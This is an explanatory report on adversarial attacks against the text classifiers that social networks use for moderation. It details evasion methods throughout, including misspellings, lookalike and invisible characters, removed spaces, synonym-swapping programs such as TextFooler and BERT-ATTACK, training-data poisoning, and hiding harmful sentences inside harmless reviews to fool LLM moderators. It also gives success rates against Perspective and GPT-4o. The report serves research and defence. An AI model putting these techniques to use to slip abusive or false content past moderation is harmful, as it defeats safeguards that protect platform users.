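# Adversarial attacks on the language classifiers of social networks: attacks, defences and how they are tested

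## What platforms ask of language classifiers, and what counts as an attack

Social networks use language classifiers to find posts that break their rules. A language classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a category for it, such as "insult" or "no insult". Developers usually build one by training a model on thousands of texts that people have already sorted. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the classifier err. In the most common form, someone alters a post slightly so that readers still understand the same thing but the classifier lets it through. Spammers, propagandists and abusive users all have a motive to do this. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) traces research on such attacks back to work on spam filters in 2004.

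### One post, from upload to decision

Suppose a platform forbids insults against private individuals, and a user writes "My neighbour is a clueless muppet." The classifier cuts the text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The layers of a neural network combine these lists, and the last layer produces two raw values, z₁ for "breaks the rule" and z₀ for "does not". A function called softmax converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

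s(x) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

If z₁ exceeds z₀ by 2.31, the score s(x) is 0.91. The platform's decision f(x) is 1 if s(x) exceeds a threshold t, typically 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Each platform sets its own policy for what happens after the classifier outputs a 1. It can remove the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. It can also choose among these by score, for example by removing posts above 0.9 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to record each moderation action in a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation during an election, explains that the database has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision. The distinction matters for attacks because fooling the detector is often enough to avoid human review as well.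 Even if a person makes every final decision, a post that the classifier doesn't flag reaches that person only if a user reports it.

### Turning a rule into a label

Before training a classifier, somebody has to turn the rule into labels, with 1 for texts that break it and 0 for the rest. For toxicity and hate speech, annotators usually read posts against a written definition, and a majority vote settles the label. Misinformation is harder to define. Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, from four existing datasets, each with its own criterion for the label 1. The last four rows of the table follow BODEGA's labelling.

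| Task | What the classifier takes in | When the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and hate speech | A post or comment | Annotators find that it insults or attacks someone, as the definition describes |
| Spam | A message, often with data about the account | People have marked it as unwanted bulk or deceptive promotion |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | Journalists rated the outlet as hyperpartisan, left or right |
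| Propaganda | One sentence | It overlaps a passage in which annotators marked any of 14 propaganda techniques |
| Rumours | A post and its replies, joined into one text | The opening post contains a rumour, meaning information without a reliable source |
| Claim checking | A one-sentence claim plus evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim |

Claim checking comes closest to what most people mean by finding falsehoods. The claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" is labelled 1 when paired with evidence that Bowie sold an estimated 140 million records worldwide. Przybyła and colleagues limited the task to two answers by leaving out claims that the evidence didn't settle, but a platform has to deal with those claims too.

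The other misinformation labels are fairly loose proxies for credibility. Established sources later confirm some rumours, and a true sentence can use a propaganda technique. In the news task, the label depends on the outlet, so a sober report from a partisan site is still labelled 1. A classifier that cannot check facts learns the style of such outlets instead. Labelling by outlet also makes attacks awkward to test, because an article would keep its label even after a rewrite that removed everything partisan.

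### How far platforms have automated moderation

One month into the COVID-19 pandemic, many platforms were rushing to automate moderation, as York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. TikTok's moderation staff for the region shrank from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated. TikTok (2025) had counted only 27.8 million removals in the first half of that year. The jump coincides with new EU reporting templates, so part of it may be a change in what the company counts. These totals also cover video and all other uploads, and they do not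 show how much of the moderation language classifiers do.

Meta is the better case for text because it has described changing the kind of model it uses. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that the company had relied on AI for years to detect spam and abuse, with contractors reviewing posts by hand. In the research literature, the typical classifier of that older kind is a fine-tuned model such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which developers train further on labelled posts. An LLM moderator is much larger. Its operators can state the rule in plain words and ask whether a post breaks it. They can also fine-tune it.

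In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps wherever they consistently beat its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg reported that the new tools were built on large language models. Meta said they would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and promised that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Four insiders told the Financial Times that by June language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests for the year, and that human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised the Financial Times story in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

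Whether the new systems moderate better is in dispute. In Meta's tests, they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Neither the test results nor the employees' complaints were about posts deliberately altered to get past the model.

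The platforms' published accuracy figures also leave out successful attacks. TikTok put the precision of its automated decisions at 97.6% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share of content removed by mistake at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. Both figures concern removed posts, so a post that evades the classifier does not affect them. Successful attacks could show up in prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules. Meta derives prevalence from samples that reviewers label, but it has begun to use AI to help with that measurement too. If the measuring model has the same weaknesses as the moderating model, both could miss a disguised post.

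Even the reported share of automated decisions is less reliable than it looks. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million records that eight platforms had filed in the EU database for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports, and found problems of consistency or completeness for all eight. They also cite earlier studies in which X, Facebook and Instagram had reported heavy use of fully automated moderation while their database entries showed actions that were not fully automated. The European Commission (2026), in *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, reported that it was still discussing such inconsistencies with the platforms in December 2026. It is safe to say that automation is extensive, but the exact percentages come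 from the companies themselves.

### The formal definition

A text x has a true label y, which is the label a careful annotator would give it under the rule, and the classifier's decision is f(x). The attacker starts with a text that breaks the rule (y = 1) and that the classifier catches (f(x) = 1), and changes it into x*. If the true label of x* is still 1 but f(x*) = 0, then x* is an adversarial example.

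The post about the neighbour scored 0.91. Suppose the author drops one letter, "My neighbour is a cluless muppet", and the score falls to 0.48. (Both scores are invented.) With the threshold at 0.5, the post stays up, though it is just as insulting. The attacker only needed to move the gap between the two raw values from +2.31 to −0.08, just under zero, and the classifier still gives the text a 48% chance of being an insult.

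Przybyła and colleagues give a similar real case. A propaganda classifier (a recurrent neural network, which processes text in sequence) correctly flagged a sentence about the Trump administration and Russia, beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left", with 94.76% certainty. An attack program called BERT-ATTACK tried 26 reformulations and succeeded by changing "Despite" to "Given", which led the classifier to return "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. They count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning. One could object that "despite" concedes a point while "given" offers a reason, but the loaded word "hysteria" is still there, and an annotator who marked the first version as propaganda would probably mark the second too.

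That quibble is the hard part of the definition. Flipping f is easy to verify by running the classifier; checking that y has stayed the same takes a human judgement, and researchers mostly replace it with a measure of similarity. The usual practice is to fix a minimum similarity and count how many decisions flip. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows where to put the minimum: how many words can one swap in a genuine news story before it stops being credible? Their own measure counts only texts that flip the decision and grades each by how close it stays to the original:

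BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. The neighbour post has 34 characters and lost one, which gives 1 − 1/34, or about 0.97. Because the three values are multiplied, an attack that ruins the meaning cannot make up for it by changing few characters. The product is still an estimate, since deleting "not" removes only three letters but can reverse a claim. BLEURT's training covers such contradictions, but a high score does not prove that the original label is still correct.

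### Failures that resemble attacks

Classifiers make many mistakes that no attacker causes. If the classifier had given the original neighbour post a 0.3, that would be an ordinary error, because nobody had altered the post to evade it. Such errors are common, both in missing harmful posts and in flagging harmless ones. The European Commission (2026), in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, reported that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions on users' posts or accounts in two years. That number shows how often moderation goes wrong, or at least gets revised, but it doesn't measure how easily somebody can evade it.

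A classifier's accuracy can also drop without any attack, when a new event brings names and stories that were not in its training posts. The rumour task in BODEGA includes such a change of topic. Its training threads concern five events, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, while the threads for testing attacks all concern a sixth, the 2015 attack on Charlie Hebdo. If the classifier misjudges an unaltered Charlie Hebdo thread, the change of topic may be the cause. In this report, an altered thread is an adversarial example only if the classifier judged it correctly before the alteration and wrongly afterwards.

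People confuse jailbreaks with evasion now that both can involve large language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce text its developer has forbidden, such as abuse. In evasion, a person has already written the abuse, and the classifier fails to detect it.

### What attackers know, see and want

Studies differ widely in how much access they give the attacker, and their success rates mean little without that information. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including all its parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and use it to target the word that matters most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's output.

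Przybyła and colleagues consider both the white-box and black-box settings unrealistic for a social network. Platforms seldom publish their models and probably update them often as topics change, so an attacker is unlikely to have white-box access. The black-box setting assumes too little knowledge, since developers tend to adopt the same few successful designs and an outsider can make a decent guess. Their compromise is a grey-box setting, in which the attacker gets the decision and score for any text, a general description of the model's design, and the training data. This is generous to the attacker, because someone who guesses that a platform uses something like BERT still doesn't have its training data. With those data, an attacker could build a surrogate, a private stand-in for the target, and test against it without limit, whereas caps on submissions to the real service may end the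 search early.

The output an attacker sees matters as much as what they already know. Suppose a first attempt on the neighbour post lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.78. An attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped and can build on it, while one who sees only decisions gets a 1 both times and learns almost nothing. Ordinary users often get even less information, because a platform can reduce a post's reach without telling them its decision in a form they can use for testing.

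An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer in any way, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. In moderation, the useful target is to have harmful text classified as acceptable. Przybyła and colleagues therefore restrict their targeted test to non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged. An untargeted test also counts it as a success when an attack makes a harmless sentence look like propaganda, or changes the answer on a text that the classifier had already misjudged. Only about 29% of the sentences in BODEGA's propaganda data are labelled as propaganda (label 1), so most of the sentences in an untargeted test are ones that a propagandist would have no need to disguise.

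### Evasion, poisoning and the first review of the field

The attacks described so far are all evasion, in which the attacker alters a post to get it past a trained classifier. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier later errs in a way that suits the attacker. Someone who managed to slip many posts containing "muppet" into the training data with the label 0 might never need to misspell anything, because the next version of the classifier would treat the word as harmless for every user. Evasion requires only the ability to post, while poisoning requires some influence over the training data. How much influence outsiders have depends on where a platform gets its labels. For instance, Meta's LLM moderators were trained partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human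 reviewers*.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, by Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), was the first survey of this field to focus on social networks. Earlier surveys had covered attacks on language models in general, or on text together with images. Alsmadi and colleagues cover six applications: rumours, satire, clickbait and spam, hate speech, misinformation, and sentiment analysis (working out whether a text is positive or negative). They define an attack as manipulation of the inputs, the model or both. This definition includes poisoning, though most of the attacks they describe are evasion. They classify attacks by what the attacker knows and wants, and by whether the attack changes characters, words or whole sentences. They found little research on attacks that combine these levels.

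A journal version followed in December 2023 as *Adversarial NLP for Social Network Applications*, covering the same six applications. The 2021 survey is still a good guide to the older attacks, but the models in its tables are mostly small neural networks, with BERT as the newest named target. It predates LLM moderators and the chatbots that now let anyone rewrite a post in seconds. Larger models are not always harder to attack. Przybyła and colleagues found attacks up to 27% more successful on classifiers fine-tuned from Gemma, a family of Google language models much larger than BERT, than on BERT.

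## Changes to spelling, spacing and characters

Most people who read "My neighbour is a cluless muppet" understand "cluless" as "clueless", because they recognise familiar words partly by shape and partly from the rest of the sentence. Psychologists have found that the middle letters of a word matter less for readability than the first and last. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) used this finding in *All You Need is "Love"* to generate typos that people can still read.

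A classifier has only the pieces into which it cuts the text. A program called a tokenizer makes these pieces, or tokens, and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. It might split the two versions of the insult like this (the exact pieces differ from model to model):

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| My neighbour is a clueless muppet | my · neighbour · is · a · clueless · muppet |
| My neighbour is a cluless muppet | my · neighbour · is · a · cl · ules · s · muppet |

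"Clueless" appeared in many training posts with the label 1, so the classifier learned numbers for that token that raise the score. It did not learn to raise the score for "cl", "ules" and "s" in a row, which is how it reads "cluless". The missing letter has therefore removed one of the two tokens that marked the post as an insult. "Muppet" is still there, and a network that uses context may recover some of the lost information. Older classifiers that work with whole words lose more, because they replace every word missing from their vocabulary, whether "cluless" or "zxqv", with the same "unknown" token.

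The effect of changing one letter also depends on the tokenizer. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) describes three common types. Byte Pair Encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by merging single characters into longer pieces. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges but picks the pairs differently. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and trims it. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, added letters to words and found that models with BPE or WordPiece were vulnerable while those with Unigram were not. One of their changes, quoted in The Hacker News' *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI* (2025), turns "idiot" into "hidiot". A likely explanation is that WordPiece works from the left and takes the longest piece it can find, such as "hid", which breaks up the insult, while Unigram compares different ways of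 splitting the whole word and can choose "h" plus "idiot".

### The kinds of change

| Change | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | mupept | Two neighbouring letters change places |
| Deletion | mupet | One letter drops out |
| Insertion | muppeet | The word gains a letter, often a doubled one |
| Substitution | muxpet, mupp3t | Another character replaces a letter; "leetspeak" uses digits that resemble it |
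| Lookalike (homoglyph) | muppet, with a Cyrillic "e" | A character from another script looks the same but has a different code |
| Invisible character | muppet, apparently unaltered | A character with no visible shape sits between the letters |
| Joined words | cluelessmuppet | The space disappears |
| Split word | mup pet, mup.pet | A space or punctuation mark breaks the word |

A human reviewer can see a typo, but lookalike and invisible characters leave the post looking unchanged. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, explains that such characters are often outside a model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer returns an "unknown" token or splits the text into the wrong pieces. The same is true of control characters that reverse the direction of text or delete a neighbouring character on screen.

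*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of lookalike characters on a detector of AI-written text built from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. With 5% of characters replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts evaded the detector. With 20% replaced, 41% did, and replacing more did not raise the evasion rate further. Like moderation classifiers, the detector depended on familiar tokens, although it was built for a different task.

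### DeepWordBug: finding the words that matter

Random typos waste most of their effect on words that hardly influence the score. DeepWordBug, an attack program by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, first works out which words to alter. It is a black-box attack that relies on seeing scores. For each word xᵢ, it submits the text with that word replaced by "unknown" and measures how far the score F falls:

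effect(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neighbour post scores 0.91. It scores 0.50 without "clueless", 0.60 without "muppet" and 0.90 without "neighbour". The effects are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.01, so the program puts "clueless" first. A six-word post takes seven trial texts, and the number of trial texts grows in proportion to the post's length.

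Gao and colleagues also tried word rankings designed for networks that process words in order. One compares the score of the text up to and including a word with the score of the text before it. Another compares the score of the text from the word to the end with the score of the text after it, and a third combines the two comparisons.

The second stage misspells words one at a time in ranked order, using a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion, until it reaches a limit on edits. A swap counts as two edits and the others as one. The type of edit hardly matters for a word-based model, since any misspelling outside the vocabulary becomes "unknown". Swaps did worse only because they used up the limit faster.

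With a limit of 30 edits, the best ranking cut the accuracy of a word-based network by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets, while editing randomly chosen words cut it by 7%. On spam e-mails, the best ranking cut accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. Under its own best ranking, a network that took in single characters lost 49% of its accuracy on average, but on spam its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 76.4%.

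Thirty edits is a lot for a short text. The spam e-mails averaged 190 words, so the program altered about one word in six. The news items averaged 41 words, so it could misspell nearly three quarters of them, and social media posts are usually even shorter. The attack was also untargeted, so the figures include harmless e-mails that were classified as spam after the edits. The comparison with random edits is more convincing than the size of the drop. Newer classifiers still perform fairly well on text with random noise. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), an ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 81.2% after random insertions at a rate of 15% of characters. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually offending, with recall, the share of offending posts that the classifier finds.

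### Perspective and the insults it missed

The best-documented target is Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score for any comment. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers attacked the service for years because anyone could query it. It closes at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

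Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine sample comments from Perspective's website and respelled the abusive words by hand. The originals scored 79% to 91% for toxicity, and the respelled versions scored 2% to 20%. A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the same respellings and then tried their own attack. The table gives four of the nine comments, with the respelled words in brackets.

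| Comment | Original, 2017 | Respelled, 2017 | Same respelling, 2018 | Spaces removed and "love" added, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … If you think differently you're an idiot (idiiot) | 84% | 20% | 94% | 35% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer … (st.upid) | 86% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class (st.upid, ig.norant) | 91% | 11% | 53% | 37% |
| It's stupid and wrong (stuipd) | 89% | 17% | 82% | 35% |

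Nine hand-picked successes prove that the weakness existed, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to search for one that worked. Misspellings that worked in one comment tended to work in others, and an attacker could compile a dictionary of them.

By 2018, eight of the nine respelled comments scored above 40%, Perspective's upper limit at the time for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Google had updated the model. However, their own attack brought all nine comments below 40%, so the model was still not robust in general.

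That attack turns the neighbour post into "Myneighbourisacluelessmuppet love". A word-based model sees the whole insult as a single unknown token, so "love" is the only word it recognises. Five word-based hate-speech classifiers fell to an F1 of 0.01 or less. Two character-based ones fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because removing the spaces leaves most letter sequences intact. Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that joined text takes more effort to read. Hateful words can turn a harmless post into hate speech, but adding "love" to an insult doesn't make it less insulting. The added word exploits classifiers that miss this difference because they weigh friendly words against hateful ones.

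Spacing has remained a weak point. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested seven attacks on hate-speech detection and found that inserting underscores and removing spaces were the strongest single changes. Combining underscores with leetspeak worked best overall.

Jigsaw's answer was a model without a fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that reads bytes, the small units in which computers store text (one for each plain English letter). At each position, the network scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to those scores. "Cluless" still contains the blocks "clu" and "less", so the typo hides less of what the model learned to recognise.

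Lees and colleagues tested the new model, which reads bytes, on English comments in which they had replaced up to half the letters with readable stand-ins, such as "4" or "@" for "a". It beat the existing Perspective and two other models at every level of disguise, but all four got worse as the disguise got heavier. Reading bytes helps, but the model still has to learn that "1d10t" is an insult.

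### Innocent text that scored as toxic

Hosseini and colleagues also inserted "not" into the nine comments. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, against 89% for the original, and none of the negated comments scored below 65%. This is the opposite error, because adding "not" changes the meaning and the correct label but barely changes the score.

Both errors come from relying too heavily on particular words. The score drops sharply when the word "stupid" is broken up, but stays high when the word is intact, whatever the sentence means. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix both errors, because it would have to be below 17% to catch "It's stuipd and wrong" and above 83% to let "It's not stupid and wrong" through.

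Friendly swearing caused the same problem. In Gröndahl and colleagues' test, adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 3% to 82%. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found the same problem with SASS, a benchmark of 250 sentences they wrote to test meaning rather than spelling. Perspective flagged all 18 harmless sentences containing swear words and missed nearly all the polite but hostile ones, such as "We don't admit people from your race in this forum", which scored 35.8%. Its F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 that was given a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 still flagged 83% of the harmless swearing.

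The gap between Perspective and GPT-3 is partly due to how Piedras and colleagues built the test. They chose 15 of the 25 sentences in each toxic category only from sentences that Perspective scored below 50%, but did not filter by GPT-3's scores. On 1,000 posts from another hate-speech benchmark, the two systems' F1 scores were 0.48 and 0.52. Piedras and colleagues set the correct labels themselves, and some are disputable. For example, they labelled "You shouldn't think that way" as toxic gaslighting. It is also uncertain which Perspective model they tested. They describe it as the byte-reading model, but Jigsaw launched that model for ten new languages in December 2021 and left existing languages, including English, for later.

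Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, returned to negation with 800 comments in which they had put "not" before the toxic words. Perspective scored only 0.3% of them as non-toxic. Their remedy leaves the classifier alone and corrects its output:

1. A grammar program finds the words that "not" applies to and splits the comment into negated and ordinary segments.
2. Perspective scores each segment separately.
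3. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the program replaces its score s with 1 − s.
4. It averages the segment scores, weighting each by its number of words.

In the climate comment, "not an idiot" scores 0.932 on its own, which the method changes to 0.068. The whole comment's score drops from 0.8 to about 0.1. This version classified 82% of the comments correctly in one test set and 87% in the other. A second version, which estimates the weights from Perspective's scores, reached 84% and 86%. Replacing the negated words with antonyms classified only 37–42% correctly, partly because many insults have no antonym.

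Every comment in both sets was negated and "non-toxic" was always the right answer, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. The tests therefore don't measure how much real abuse the remedy would let through. "You are not just an idiot, you are a bore" is an insult that contains a negation, and averaging by length could reduce the effect of a short insult on a long comment's score. The scores may also be several years old, since Alexiou and Mertoguno last accessed some of their sources in April 2022.

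### What LLM moderators read through

Large language models also use tokenizers, but they were trained on far more misspelled text and make better use of context. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 false claims about COVID-19 in seven ways and asked seven language models whether each was misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, the model they report in most detail, still flagged over 80% of the claims when five words had nonsense spellings. Misspellings that produced a different real word worked better, because they introduced a wrong meaning instead of leaving the model to guess the intended word. They estimate that about four of these were enough to hide half the claims.

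In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) ran DeepWordBug against 13 moderation systems. It got 9.2% of harmful texts past GPT-4o, 5.2% past Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 22.5% past Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that Meta built for moderation. An attack with lookalike characters did only slightly better. Even these low rates probably overstate the effect of the attacks, because they include texts that the systems would have missed anyway. GPT-4o missed up to 11% of the unaltered texts, depending on the category, and Llama Guard 3 missed up to 25%. Running a spelling checker on the texts first might lower the rates further.

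Invisible characters are harder for language models to handle, at least in large numbers. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted them after every character of school maths problems, which turns "the" into six tokens. One invisible character each time cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from 95.6% to 57.5%, and three cut it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a stronger model, still solved 70.6% of the problems with three. Larger models in the same family consistently did better, and telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise first raised its accuracy with one invisible character from 57.5% to 72.8%. These figures do not carry over directly to moderation, because losing one number ruins a maths problem, whereas a moderator may need to recover only the insult.

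The most effective trick in Yang and colleagues' tests changed the layout and left the words intact. They scattered the words of a harmful sentence through a positive hotel or film review and highlighted them so that readers would see the hidden message, which 92% of participants in their user study recognised. GPT-4o detected 89–100% of the harmful sentences when they were written plainly, but less than 5% when they were hidden this way. Even the most resistant systems detected less than 17%. Some sites, such as Reddit, don't offer highlighting, but other layouts also worked within three attempts. As in the "love" example, harmless text outweighs the abuse, but here the harmless text is a whole review.

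Tests in English may also overstate how well the models perform. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, found that language models still moderate Chinese text poorly when writers replace characters with ones of similar shape. Changing the offending words impaired moderation more than changing the words around them, and characters borrowed from other scripts were especially difficult. Smaller classifiers have more trouble with spacing and symbols. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a BERT-type model misjudged 35% of texts with altered spacing or syllable structure and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis, compared with 27% when the respelling kept the pronunciation. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, still failed mainly on inserted spaces, lookalike characters and leetspeak.

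## Replacing words while keeping the meaning

A spelling checker can turn "cluless" back into "clueless", but it has nothing to correct in "My neighbour is an ignorant muppet". That sentence is still an insult. If the classifier learned mostly from posts containing "clueless", though, "ignorant" may raise the score too little to get the post flagged. Programs that replace whole words search for such substitutes automatically. Most of them work like this:

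1. Rank the words by how much the score depends on each of them, as DeepWordBug does.
2. List possible substitutes for the word at the top of the ranking.
3. Discard substitutes that break the grammar or change the meaning.
4. Submit the text with each remaining substitute. If one flips the decision, stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the score most and move on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, because the program takes the best change at each step and never undoes it. It is fast, but it can miss two substitutes that do little separately but would flip the decision together. It also needs the classifier's scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a method for an attacker who sees only decisions. The attacker replaces random words until the decision flips, then restores the original words wherever the decision stays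 flipped.

### Four ways to find a substitute

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds substitutes with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together. TextFooler uses a set of vectors adjusted to identify synonyms. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours above a minimum similarity and keeps those with the same part of speech. A second model then compares the whole altered sentence with the original and rejects substitutes that change the meaning too much. If several remaining substitutes change the classifier's decision, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original.

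Both the ranking of words and the checks on substitutes matter. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. In one review, the program replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the sentence comparison, but with "mise" when it didn't. Some bad substitutes still pass the checks, as when "shows" became "testify" in "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

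PWWS, the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. WordNet is little help with names, so PWWS replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with the name of the same type that occurs most often in texts with other labels. This may be harmless in a film review, but changing a place in a news report changes what the report claims.

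PWWS also ranks words differently. For each word wᵢ it finds the synonym that lowers the score most, calls that drop ΔPᵢ, and combines it with the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the same effect that DeepWordBug measures:

priority(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

In the invented figures for the neighbour post, "clueless" had a saliency of 0.41 and "muppet" 0.31. With 0.01 for "neighbour" and 0 for the other three words, the softmax gives 0.22 for "clueless" and 0.20 for "muppet". Suppose the best synonym for "clueless" lowers the score by 0.20 and the best one for "muppet" lowers it by 0.30. Multiplying each drop by its softmax value gives priorities of 0.044 and 0.059, so PWWS replaces "muppet" first, whereas TextFooler would start with "clueless". Because the softmax narrows the differences in saliency, the drop in score from a substitute affects the order more than the saliency of the original word.

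Replacements from a thesaurus or a set of word vectors are not based on the rest of the sentence. BERT's are, because it learned to predict missing words from their context. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used an ordinary copy of BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. The program masks each word in turn to rank the words by their importance to the classifier, then takes the copy's most likely suggestions for the important positions. It leaves the original word visible when generating suggestions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

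A replacement word can fit the context and still mean the opposite of the original. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they acknowledge that the suggested replacements can still include antonyms or unrelated words. One of their successful attacks changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", which made the classifier label a favourable review as negative.

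*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses genetic search to look for combinations of words. The program starts with 60 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a near neighbour that a language model accepts in that position. It scores all 60 and keeps the best one for the next generation. To create the rest of that generation, it picks pairs of versions, favouring those with better scores, and takes each word at random from one or the other (crossover). It then replaces one more word in each new version (mutation). The search runs for up to 20 generations.

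The method flipped 97% of decisions on film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy search using the same substitutes. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot". These and a few other swaps moved the classifier from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% confidence in "positive".

The price is the number of trial texts. Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers with three of the methods and counted the average queries per text:

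| Texts (average length) | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items sorted by topic (43 words) | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Film reviews (215 words) | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| Real and fake news articles (885 words) | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

On the news articles, BERT-ATTACK cut accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing about 1% of the words. TextFooler cut it to 19.3% but changed almost 12% of the words. Genetic search lowered it only to 58.3%, although that figure comes from just 50 articles.

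These attacks were untargeted, and Jin and colleagues noticed that TextFooler could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but that making it label a fake article as real was much harder. A publisher of fake news needs fake articles to pass as real, so the drop in accuracy overstates how useful the attack is to them.

### How "Despite" became "Given"

An attack on a short text can require very few trials. BERT-ATTACK needed 26 trial versions of the 23-word sentence about the Trump administration and Russia. Masking each word once takes 23 versions, so if the count includes those, the program tried only about three substitutes before "Given" worked.

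Changing the single word "Despite", which carries little of the sentence's message, changed the classifier's answer from "propaganda" with 94.76% confidence to "no propaganda" with 54.65%. The raw score for "propaganda" minus the raw score for "no propaganda" fell from about +2.9 to −0.2. The classifier, a small recurrent network (BiLSTM), was the weakest in the benchmark, with an F1 of 0.49 on propaganda, so other models may not depend on "Despite" in the same way.

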